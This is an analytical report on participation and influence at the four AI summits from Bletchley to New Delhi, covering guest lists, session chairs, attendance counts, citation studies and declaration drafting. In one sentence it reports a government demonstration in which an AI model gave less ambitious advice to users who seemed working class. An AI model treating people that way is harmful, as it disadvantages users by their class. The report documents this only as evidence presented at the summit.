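Of Bletchley's 46 academic and civil society bodies, 21 had their main office in the United States and 13 in the United Kingdom, together 74 per cent. Canada had three and China two. Argentina, The Gambia, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and the location of one group, Real ML, is unclear. The American share was similar among industry bodies. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an article on the British technology news site UKTN, found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

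The list included the National University of Córdoba from Argentina and the African Commission from The Gambia. The commission monitors human rights and is not a research institute, so the list had no African university or think tank. It also had no institute from India.

Of the nine institutions in Seoul, three were American, two Chinese, two South Korean, one British and one Canadian. American and British institutions were less dominant in this smaller group than before, but it still included none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

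Oxford University has three entries on the Bletchley list (the university itself, the Blavatnik School of Government and the Oxford Internet Institute), and Stanford has two. Counting each university once would reduce the group from 46 to 43.

The British organisers had ties to two of the bodies listed under academia and civil society. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), from a parliamentary hearing held a week after the summit, the prime minister had two personal representatives for the event. One, the technology investor Matt Clifford, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. The other, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave at the Blavatnik School. The government may have recorded where its own representatives worked, in which case two of the 46 were there as organisers. If other people from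 these bodies attended, the ties still show how small the host's circle was.

The four organisations that hosted official events before the summit (the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK) also got places, but none was on the Seoul list.

### Safety researchers, policy institutes and rights groups

Before the Bletchley summit began, critics said the government had favoured people worried about future catastrophes over those who study present harms. To examine this, the table below sorts the institutes by field. Each body counts once, under its main work in the year of the summit. A university goes in the first row unless the list names a specialised centre within it.

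| Main work | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academies covering many subjects | 16 | 3 |
| Policy research and advice | 14 | 4 |
| AI research in general | 6 | 1 |
| Rights and accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Technical safety | 2 | 1 |
| Research funding | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

The two technical safety groups at Bletchley were the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety, both American. The five rights groups were the African Commission, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Mozilla Foundation. At least four of the policy institutes (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute) were known for work on extreme risks. Together with the technical groups, they make at least six organisations, about the same number as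 the rights groups.

Emran Mian, a senior official at the British science and technology ministry, answered questions about the guest list at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When an MP suggested that some organisations had felt left out, Mian replied that the reporting had been slightly overdone and that he did not think the published list favoured groups interested in only one category of risk. He was defending his own department's event, but the list roughly supports his second point.

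None of the five rights groups returned for Seoul. The six bodies that did return were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila. The newcomers were two South Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, which runs public tests of AI models and is the only technical group in the Seoul column. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence both work on present harms such as bias, so they could still raise the subject. But no organisation on the list existed mainly to defend rights, even though the hosts had made inclusivity one of the summit's three priorities.

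AI Now's coding is debatable because the institute also does policy research. A bigger problem is that 16 of the 46 bodies are in the general row, and the list does not name the people they sent. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, is in that row because it covers every science, but its representative was Yi Zeng, whom the memo by Velasco and colleagues also lists under the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If several universities sent people with interests like his, the safety group was larger than the coding suggests. The rights group could also have been larger, if universities sent lawyers or sociologists.

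### Who chaired and who spoke first at Bletchley

The first day had eight roundtables, in two sets of four. The UK government summaries name the chairs.

| Subject of the roundtable | Chair | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne | Government of Canada |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo | Government of Singapore |
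| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake | Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan | UK government |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay | Partnership on AI |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean | UK government |

Half of the chairs came from research or civil society bodies, a larger share than these groups had of the guest list. No one from a company or multilateral organisation chaired a session. Someone from an American think tank chaired the roundtable on international cooperation, although this was an obvious subject for the UN or the OECD.

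Chairing gave these four some influence over the published record, but it is hard to say how much. The summary of Schaake's roundtable calls the societal risks of existing frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", which went well beyond the government's original focus on catastrophic dangers. A day later, in its summary of the whole summit, the UK government reported only "suggestions" that such risks might pose an "urgent threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

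Strong proposals also came from sessions chaired by ministers. The summary of Teo's session on loss of control mentions greater restrictions on some frontier AI development and "potentially even a pause". The summaries do not attribute points to individuals, so an outsider cannot tell whether this point came from a researcher, a company or another government.

The most prominent research body at Bletchley, the UK government's own Frontier AI Taskforce, was not on the guest list. The Taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute. The government's programme listed it in the opening session, alongside the technology secretary and countries at the forefront of AI development. Clifford told MPs that every roundtable then began with a presentation of the institute's early work. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

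Speaking first in every room is a considerable advantage because the others then respond to what they have just seen. The government thus provided both the questions and the first evidence, and the independent researchers had to work from there. Mian acknowledged that much of the government's work had not been peer reviewed.

### The second day's separate list

The official list covers both days, but many of the organisations on it did not take part in the most important meeting. "Day two had a separate invite list," Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The prime minister met a small group to agree on testing models before release, while the technology secretary chaired a parallel meeting for ministers from all the countries present.

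The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists the participants in the prime minister's session as leaders from ten countries and the EU, and AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not list a research institute, the UN or the OECD. But the government's summary of the summit says civil society representatives met leaders and developers that day, and the programme had listed "experts" among the expected attendees.

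Both accounts can be correct if the statement names only those who agreed to the testing plan. In that case, a few researchers heard the discussion and perhaps contributed to it, but the public does not know who they were. British ministers chaired all three of the day-two roundtables for which the government published summaries.

China's minister attended the parallel meeting, not the leaders' session. Clifford said organisers had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries, because it concerned intrusive security testing and because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A stable inner group had formed by the second summit, though the full participant lists do not show it.

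### One person each

The UK government says about 150 representatives attended Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives a cap of 100 people. The lower figure is hard to accept, because the guest list included 120 organisations besides the host and each presumably sent at least one person. The cap may have been an early plan or applied to only part of the event.

The 121 participants sent 150 people, an average of 1.2 each, so most institutes must have sent one person. At a large university, that person's views may have been a poor guide to what colleagues thought. If everyone took part and split evenly among the four simultaneous roundtables, each would have had 37 or 38 people. In a 90-minute session, each person would then have had less than two and a half minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for the opening presentation. Speaking time was probably divided much less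 equally, since a minister can usually speak for longer than a researcher.

A list also gives a head of government and a junior official the same weight. Velasco and colleagues note that differences in rank at the summits can create tension and suggest that some countries are less committed. Rank matters to an institute because an hour with a minister who can change a policy may be more useful than a day with officials who can only report back.

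### Totals for Paris

The official statement from Paris, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, mentions participants from over 100 countries and lists the kinds of organisation present but does not name individual organisations. CSIS puts the total at more than 1,000. According to a background text dated three days before the summit and reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025), almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of the private sector and civil society were expected.

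The first figure of about a thousand counts all participants, while the second is a forecast that leaves out governments. Neither separates research institutes from software companies. CSIS describes around 100 side events over about ten days. The French government organised some of them, and others were independent. A researcher could easily have spent a week at Paris summit events without entering the Grand Palais, where the leaders met.

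Paris cannot be included in the comparison of shares because the French government did not publish the names, and a total of 1,000 people could come from 900 organisations or from 300. Without the names, readers also cannot check whether the rights groups missing from Seoul returned or whether many African institutes attended.

### Totals for New Delhi

India's figures are far larger and much harder to interpret. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a post from the Indian government's digital services division, reports about 600,000 in-person attendees, more than 900,000 online views, and delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives the same numbers in the same words, so it is not separate confirmation.

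Other totals are lower. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by Fathom, an American non-profit that took part, gives more than 250,000 registered attendees. AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?* gives a forecast of more than 250,000 "delegates" over the week. Before the summit, NeGD reported just over 35,000 registrations to date.

Attendance is normally lower than registration, but here the attendance figure is more than twice the registration figure. The Indian government may have counted entries, so someone who came on four days would be counted four times. It may also have included people who visited the exhibition without registering for the conference. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, forecast over 250,000 visitors for the exhibition alone. Even the number of sessions is uncertain, since the magazine reports over 500 and Fathom reports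 400.

None of these units can be compared with Bletchley's 121 participants. The 600,000 figure counts a student who walked round the exhibition the same as a UN official who addressed ministers. The growth from 150 people to 600,000 shows that the event became much easier to enter, but not how many institutes spoke to a government.

Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that an Indian foreign ministry spokesman at the closing press conference counted 20 world leaders, 45 delegations at ministerial level and 100 countries. By that count, about 35 countries, or more if the first two groups overlap, sent somebody below the rank of minister.

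As a rough comparison, international organisations made up 7 of the 35 governments and international organisations at Bletchley (20 per cent), 3 of 23 on the Seoul list (13 per cent) and about 20 of 120 in New Delhi (17 per cent). Their share therefore fell in Seoul and partly recovered in New Delhi, and 20 is by far the highest official figure for any of the summits. But the Indian government did not name the 20 organisations in these totals, and it may have used a broader definition than the UK did. A regional development bank and a UN agency would each count as one organisation.

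The summit's website did list key attendees, but the list named individuals and it changed. AI Magazine reports that an Indian politician shared screenshots showing the removal of Bill Gates's name. His foundation first insisted that he would attend and then announced his withdrawal, according to *Scaling the summit* in Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. People noticed because Gates is famous. If a small institute had withdrawn because it could not pay for flights, no public record would show that it had planned to come.

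## Tracing influence through citations and declaration texts

Guest lists show who attended a summit, but not whether anyone used their contributions. To trace influence in official documents, researchers can count the academic papers that intergovernmental bodies cite in their reports, or compare a declaration with earlier drafts and proposals. Citation counts suit long reports with reference lists, such as those of the World Bank. Summit declarations are a few pages long and have no reference lists, so researchers can only compare texts.

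### Which papers intergovernmental bodies cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied 230,737 papers that intergovernmental bodies cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023, and linked each paper to its authors. They took the citations from Overton, which indexes policy documents and detects the research they cite, and identified the authors using Scopus, a database of academic papers.

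Intergovernmental bodies have directly cited only 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015. In the same study, 93.3 per cent of papers connect to policy indirectly, but this is weak evidence of influence because the links can run in either direction. A paper counts as connected even if it only cites something that the World Bank also cited.

Three things helped to predict which papers got a direct citation:

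- The journal mattered. Intergovernmental bodies cited 24 per cent of the papers in *Environmental Research Letters* and 6.9 per cent of those in *Nature*.
- So did the paper's own references. If none of them had a policy citation, the paper had a 0.25 per cent chance of getting one. With more than eight such references, the chance was about 30 per cent.
- The authors' record made a large difference too. Once any co-author had eight or more policy-cited papers, the chance exceeded 10 per cent.

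Journals, references and authors' records also account for much of the gap between countries. Intergovernmental bodies cited only 37 per cent as many Chinese papers as one would expect from the number published. The figure was 40 per cent for India and 247 per cent for the UK. After Asatani and colleagues allowed for these factors, the figures were 84 per cent for China, 104 per cent for India and 107 per cent for the UK.

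India's gap almost disappears after adjusting for journal, which suggests that Indian researchers are disadvantaged mainly by where they publish. This does not make the gap fair. If a researcher in Pune finds it harder to get into the journals that UN staff read, the adjustment hides a barrier that matters to anyone studying whose voices are missing.

The institutions behind the papers are even more concentrated. Of the 200 institutions with the most papers cited in policy documents, 59 are American, 29 British, 16 Australian and seven Chinese. Those in sub-Saharan Africa are mainly South African universities, with the University of Ghana as an exception.

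### A few influential scientists

Asatani and colleagues sorted the papers into 23 fields based on which papers cite each other. In each field they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, ranked the authors by total credit, and took people from the top of the list until the group accounted for 30 per cent of the field's policy-cited papers. They call this group "policy-influential scientists".

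In climate modelling, the group has 258 members, or 0.62 per cent of the authors whom intergovernmental bodies cited. In data science and AI, the group makes up 3.5 per cent of cited authors. The climate scientists collaborate closely, whereas the 300 most cited people in data science and AI have no obvious core of collaborators. The UN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dominate the citing for climate, but no single organisation does so for AI.

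Influence over AI policy therefore seems to be more widely spread, although just 3.5 per cent of authors still account for nearly a third of the papers. Team size may explain part of the difference. Climate papers often have many authors, and people who appear on only one or two of them increase the total, which makes the influential group look proportionally smaller.

The AI field's name is also slightly misleading. The field has 4,620 papers, 2 per cent of the total, and its typical words include "public", "digital", "platform", "work" and "smart" as well as "AI". Its leading authors include Rob Kitchin, a geographer who studies smart cities; Mark Graham, who studies online gig work; and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher then at the Alan Turing Institute. All three study how digital technology affects society and government. The 3.5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of who influences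 policy on the dangers of advanced models, the subject that led governments to begin the summits.

Whether a small group is a problem depends on what governments need. Asatani and colleagues suggest that a tightly connected field can give clear advice quickly, while a scattered one may bring out more perspectives but takes longer to reach a view. They found some evidence of a division of labour in climate research: terms for advanced climate models appeared mostly or only in papers with an influential author, while phrases about irrigation, groundwater and Arctic wildlife appeared only in papers without one. Intergovernmental bodies that relied only on the 258 influential authors would therefore have had advanced models but missed some of the observations.

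Intergovernmental bodies also tend to cite the same papers. Papers by influential scientists were cited by 1.73 times as many of these bodies as other papers were. The UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization usually cited new work first. If the UN, the World Bank and a regional development bank all cite one study, a reader may mistake this for three separate judgements when the regional bank has only followed the larger bodies.

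### Standing, contacts or better papers?

Influential scientists might get more citations because they choose subjects that officials care about. To test this, Asatani and colleagues looked at research on climate action. For each paper by an influential climate scientist, they used software to find other papers with very similar abstracts, published within a year of it by an entirely different team with no influential members.

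This produced 2,450 pairs. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the influential scientists' papers, compared with 28.1 per cent of the similar papers. Subject matter alone cannot explain a gap that large. The researchers suggest the gap may come from close relationships between these scientists and officials. They also found that 97 of the 258 influential scientists had been IPCC authors.

Being an IPCC author could plausibly increase the influence of a scientist's own papers. IPCC authors help decide which papers go into the report, know their own work best, and meet officials from many governments. A scientist with an equally good paper but no such role depends on someone on the team finding it.

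But the comparison does not prove that standing or contacts made the difference. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in data quality, journal reputation or how useful their results are to a ministry. The IPCC recruits accomplished scientists, so membership may be a sign of good work as well as a cause of citations. Some papers appear in more than one pair, so the sample is less informative than 2,450 independent comparisons would be.

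A more basic problem is that the test is partly circular. These scientists count as influential because intergovernmental bodies cited so many of their papers, and the test then measures whether those bodies cite their papers more. Asatani and colleagues do not describe removing the papers that put people in the influential group. It would be more convincing to identify the group from citations up to, say, 2019, and then follow only what its members published afterwards. The finding about authors' earlier records comes closer, because it uses past citations to predict later ones, but it does not compare papers on the same subject.

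There is no matched comparison for AI, and the climate result may not carry over. Climate science has had the IPCC since 1988, but AI had no equivalent during the years the study covers, which end just as the summits begin. AI now has the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel, which share some members, so policy citations in AI may well become more concentrated. Repeating the study in a few years could test this.

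### What the index misses

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. Of these, 67.1 per cent are in English, 9.3 per cent in Spanish and 6 per cent in French. American sources supply 40 per cent of the documents. Asia, Africa and Latin America are poorly covered, partly because governments differ in how much they put online.

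The American share matters little for Asatani and colleagues, since they used only documents from intergovernmental bodies. The way Overton finds references is a bigger concern. It searches the text for anything that resembles a reference, then looks for the paper in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers that publishers assign. This works best for Western reference styles. It is more likely to miss papers in languages such as Chinese or Japanese, and those in local journals that do not assign identifiers. A UN report could rely heavily on research from Indonesian journals and still appear in the data to have used very little research.

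Most documents also have no detected academic references. Murat and colleagues found at least one in 20.9 per cent of documents from intergovernmental bodies and 31 per cent of those from think tanks. Documents on politics and law were more likely to cite other policy documents than research. AI governance belongs at least partly to those fields, so counting only academic citations could miss its most common sources.

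This limits what the study can show about research institutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Concordia AI publish much of their work as reports. If an OECD official took an idea from one of these reports and cited it in full, the citation would still not add to the count of academic papers. Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such reports, informal conversations and the politics of choosing advisers. These may be the main routes to influence at summits.

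### The declarations side by side

The table compares the texts that governments adopted at the four summits. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration with the ministers' statement of the following day.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The main subject, including possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI | One of three priorities, with innovation and inclusivity | One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" | "Secure and Trusted AI"; no use of the words "safety" or "risk" |
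| Development | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Closing digital divides; the UN's development goals | A central theme, with public-interest AI | The main theme: access, skills and wider use of AI |
| Rights | Human rights among the matters to address | Human rights, privacy and democratic values | Human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | No mention |
| Role of science | Research on the risks of frontier AI | Cooperation between public safety institutes | The planned UN panel; observatories on jobs and energy | AI as a tool for scientific research |
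| Intergovernmental bodies named | None, apart from the UN in connection with its development goals | UN, OECD, Council of Europe and others | UN, UNESCO, OECD, Council of Europe, African Union, International Energy Agency | None in the text |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments agreed that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The same paragraph calls for testing and evaluation. The ministers' statement from Seoul, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, broadened the concern to "the full spectrum of AI risks", from systems already in use as well as frontier ones. The Seoul leaders' declaration, available from the Prime Minister of Canada, combined safety with human rights and the UN's development goals.

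The Paris statement, in the version EU governments received from the Council of the European Union (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025), commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and adds only a promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. At the New Delhi summit, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" as part of the solution. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the final New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) and once in the Paris statement.

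The Carnegie Endowment describes the summit series as a shift from existential risk to real-world impact, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) likewise describes a move away from safety as the organising idea. The declaration texts support both accounts. Governments had included development from the beginning, but by 2026 safety had become less prominent alongside it.

The role of science changed too. At Bletchley, governments wanted scientists to find out how dangerous AI might be, while in New Delhi they wanted laboratories to use AI for their own research and took note of a network of institutions to help with this.

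Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the International AI Safety Report, the best-known scientific product of the summit series. Governments had backed the report at Bletchley, and a full edition came out shortly before each of these two summits. The organisers may have thought that a separate publication did not need a mention, and ministers may have read the report and acted on it at home.

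Intergovernmental bodies that attend a summit are not always named in its declaration. About 20 international organisations attended in New Delhi, by the Indian government's count, but the declaration names none outside its list of endorsers. A mention does not prove influence either, since most of the names in the Paris text are in a paragraph that only acknowledges existing work. The International Energy Agency is a partial exception. Governments welcomed an observatory with the agency on AI's energy use, which gave it a specific task and is better evidence of a contribution than a place in a list.

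### When the wording was settled

EU papers show unusually clearly how the last two declarations took shape. The European Commission negotiates and endorses summit texts for the EU, but it must consult the member governments, and the Council of the EU, where those governments meet, keeps a record.

The Commission showed drafts of the Paris summit statement to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the officials could discuss each draft and send written comments, and the version of 4 February took account of these. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) confirms that all the delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

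The timetable for New Delhi was similar. The Commission announced in mid-January 2026 that it intended to enter discussions on a text, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). Readers can compare the 10 February draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) line by line with the final version.

The draft and final texts of the declaration are almost identical, and no commitment changed. The final text corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to the British spelling, adds a comma and removes a blank space for the number of countries. The heading above the endorsers now includes international organisations as well as countries. The corrections came late, since the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 13 February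 for the Commission to endorse still had the old errors.

The summit opened on 16 February, and none of the hundreds of sessions that followed altered the substance of the declaration. A researcher who spoke on a panel that week may have persuaded a minister, but it was too late to change the text. An institute that wanted different wording would have done better to contact a ministry in January.

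The comparison does not cover changes made before 10 February. The Council's cover page labels that draft "revised", so there was an earlier one, which could have been quite different. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, reports that the "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, was first proposed as an "AI Safety Commons", and that "inclusivity" was left out. The final text contains neither "safety" nor "inclusive". The 10 February draft does not contain them either, so any such changes in the declaration itself must have been made earlier.

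One possible explanation is that India wanted the United States to sign, and the American government had become hostile to both words. That fits the result, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell who asked for what without the earlier draft and the comments on it. The summit also produced a charter, two playbooks and several sets of principles. Governments "take note" of these in the declaration, which in diplomatic language means that they acknowledge them without necessarily approving them. Experts in the working groups may have had much more say over these documents than over the declaration.

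### Two proposals and their fate

One can test for influence by taking a proposal that an organisation made before the summit, looking for it in the outcome, and then asking whether governments held the same view anyway.

The best match in the four texts is with a UN proposal. The secretary-general's advisory body had proposed a regular policy dialogue and what became the UN Scientific Panel, and participants in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to start both. The wording is unambiguous, and the statement cites as its source the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

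The source also weakens the case for influence at the summit, because governments had already promised the panel and the dialogue five months before Paris and repeated the promise there. The advisory body may have had influence earlier, during the UN negotiations, but that is hard to isolate because diplomats were drafting the Compact while the experts were still writing their report. Paris gave the plan some useful support outside the UN, though the General Assembly would probably have created the panel without that support.

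The OECD's principles followed a similar route in 2019. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from a defence research institute in New Delhi, notes that the G20 endorsed similar principles in Osaka that year and has reaffirmed them since. The G20 acknowledged that it had drawn them from the OECD's recommendation. This is very clear textual evidence of influence, and it shows that an intergovernmental body's wording can spread well beyond its members. However, many G20 countries belong to the OECD and had approved its principles a month before.

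Research institutes have a weaker claim to influence. Before the New Delhi summit, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, published a report on AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. Brookings wrote afterwards that many of the summit's conversations "resonated" with the report's recommendations.

The declaration's phrase "respecting national sovereignty" is standard diplomatic language about not interfering in other states, and it has little to do with who owns the chips or trains the models. The passages on access to AI resources are more relevant, but India had its own reasons to want them, since its government was paying for computing power and Indian models before the report came out. Brookings does not claim to have caused anything, and "resonated" fairly describes two groups discussing the same problem at the same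 time.

A demand that the host had not already accepted is more revealing. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute in January, described the summits as a struggle between the hosts' ambitions, political realities and the AI industry, and called for a people-centred alternative. Governments then endorsed industry-led voluntary measures. Tougher language on companies would have been surprising, and some evidence that critics had been heard.

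One failed demand does not show that institutes have no influence. Critical ideas often take years to reach official texts, and these authors were writing for the public and other campaigners as well as for diplomats. But in all these cases, the proposals that appear in summit texts had already gained government support elsewhere.

### Who endorsed what

| Text | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
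| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | – |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | China; most countries at the ministers' session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris statement | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Nigeria, South Africa |

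Reuters reported the number of Bletchley signatories on the day of the signing in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023), and the United States and China both agreed to the text. The Seoul count is more confusing because leaders and ministers adopted separate documents, as the Australian government explains. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the ten countries in the smaller group. Three of them (Japan, South Korea and Singapore) are in Asia, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

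In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement, for different reasons. The American government had warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The statement invoked the UN and the OECD, yet two of their most powerful members did not sign it, which shows the limits of an intergovernmental body's support.

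Published totals for New Delhi range from 70 to 92, but most of them are correct for a particular day or way of counting.

- During the summit, India's technology minister expected at least 70 signatories, TIME reported.
- On 21 February, the public broadcaster gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two organisations.
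- By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which made 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An Indian government portal still gives this number in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.
- The figure of 89 countries and the EU, in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), is the same total without the agricultural fund. DGA Group gives 89 signatories, which may be the number of countries alone.
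- The foreign ministry's numbered list has 92 entries, so one more country joined later. This is the best source because anyone can check the names.

Twelve of the 90 countries are in Africa and 13 are in Latin America and the Caribbean, far more than could have endorsed the earlier texts from Bletchley or Seoul. Formal support has widened, but it is less certain that these governments helped write the text. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for instance, joined after it was final.

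The two organisations on the list, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, are an odd pair. The EU took part in the discussions on the text and had its member governments' support. The Fund finances farming projects in poor countries, so its interest in a summit about development is easy to understand. The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU have done much more work on AI policy but are not on the list. They may have lacked permission from their members to endorse a text, or India may not have asked them, so their absence is a poor guide to how much they contributed.

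An endorsement also does not show what the endorser thinks it has agreed to. On 20 February, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's support as part of a commitment to strengthening global AI governance. The same day in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration was vague enough for both the EU and the United States to endorse it.

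## What participants and organisers report

Governments had nearly finished the New Delhi declaration before the summit opened, so an organisation that wanted to influence it had to do so during the preparations. France and India both consulted widely before their summits. Officials, research institutes and campaigners have since described how the consultations worked, including who could comment on the plans and what the organisers did with the comments. Nearly all of them either helped run the process or wanted a bigger part in it.

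### The groups that prepared Paris

President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and her team spent almost a year organising the Paris summit. Five envoys under Bouverot each ran a contact group that worked on results for one theme. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives the groups' sizes in different units, so they are hard to compare.

| Theme | Who took part |
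|---|---|
| Public interest AI | More than 200 people, who had met three times |
| Trust in AI | More than 20 states, the European Commission, the main international organisations, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies |
| Global governance | 70 partners, including states, international organisations, companies and civil society |
| Future of work | Almost 40 representatives of governments, companies, employers' bodies, unions and academia |
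| Innovation and culture | Views from more than 150 organisations in 20 countries |

According to the press kit, more than 700 people took part, and some 40 countries and international institutions sat on the steering committee. The French foreign ministry reports more than 800 participants and some 30 committee members. Late arrivals could explain the ministry's higher attendance figure but not its lower committee figure.

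It is also unclear how much power the steering committee had. It included academics, companies and civil society, and the French Presidency says it met five times and gave the contact groups "high-level guidelines". According to a Council of the European Union paper, the special envoy "regularly updates" the committee, which sounds more like a briefing. Australia's government had a seat on the committee, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the committee and the working groups "led the summit outcomes". Members may have remembered their role as larger than it was, and outsiders cannot check this without minutes.

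The group on global governance left the best record. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry co-chaired it. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to map the issues that AI governance should cover. The five principles at the head of their list are the OECD's in almost the same words, although the statement does not name the OECD there. This is one of the clearest signs of an intergovernmental body's influence on the preparations.

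The group also asked international organisations and others to describe their own AI initiatives, and compiled the answers. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish the compilation because they had neither "the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify it. They left it available to the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact. Institutes outside the group got little more than a short summary of seven months' work. The rapporteurs' caution is understandable, but they could have published the document with a warning that it was unverified.

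The co-chairs conclude in that summary that the range of issues calls for a designed system of AI governance, but they admit that the question "was not properly debated within the group".

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, with civil society and academic members as well, gives a more favourable account in *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* (2025). In it, a member of the steering committee describes regular consultations and open calls for ideas. Companies in Paris signed a pledge on AI at work that covers the rights of people who label data for AI systems, and the Partnership says its guidelines informed the text. The claim is plausible because the Partnership had worked on that subject before the summit, but it is self-reported, and unions in the contact group on work may also have asked for the same thing.

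### What became of the public consultation

France also invited the public to contribute. Five organisations ran the consultation with the French Presidency: Make.org, which specialises in online consultations; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; two academic centres in Paris; and the French Digital Council, a government advisory body.

In the first part, people went online to propose ideas and vote on other people's. According to the results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, about ten each. In the second part, The Future Society gathered recommendations from more than 200 experts at universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The online participants chose to take part, so their votes are a poor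 measure of world opinion, but their proposals can still include ideas that officials have missed.

The organisers planned to send the public's answers to the contact groups, according to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (21 November 2024). On 9 December they presented the combined results at the OECD's headquarters to more than 100 people from governments, companies, international bodies, universities and civil society. EU governments first discussed a draft of the summit statement five weeks later, so the results came early enough to influence the statement.

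Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists five priorities, each with specific requests. Several of these requests resemble things that happened in Paris.

| Request | Nearest result in Paris |
|---|---|
| An "AI Commons" initiative | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million |
| A task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and work |
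| A public ranking of models by sustainability | The AI Energy Score leaderboard |
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | A renewed promise to set up the UN panel |
| Mandatory, auditable standards for efficiency | A coalition on sustainable AI, with no binding duties |

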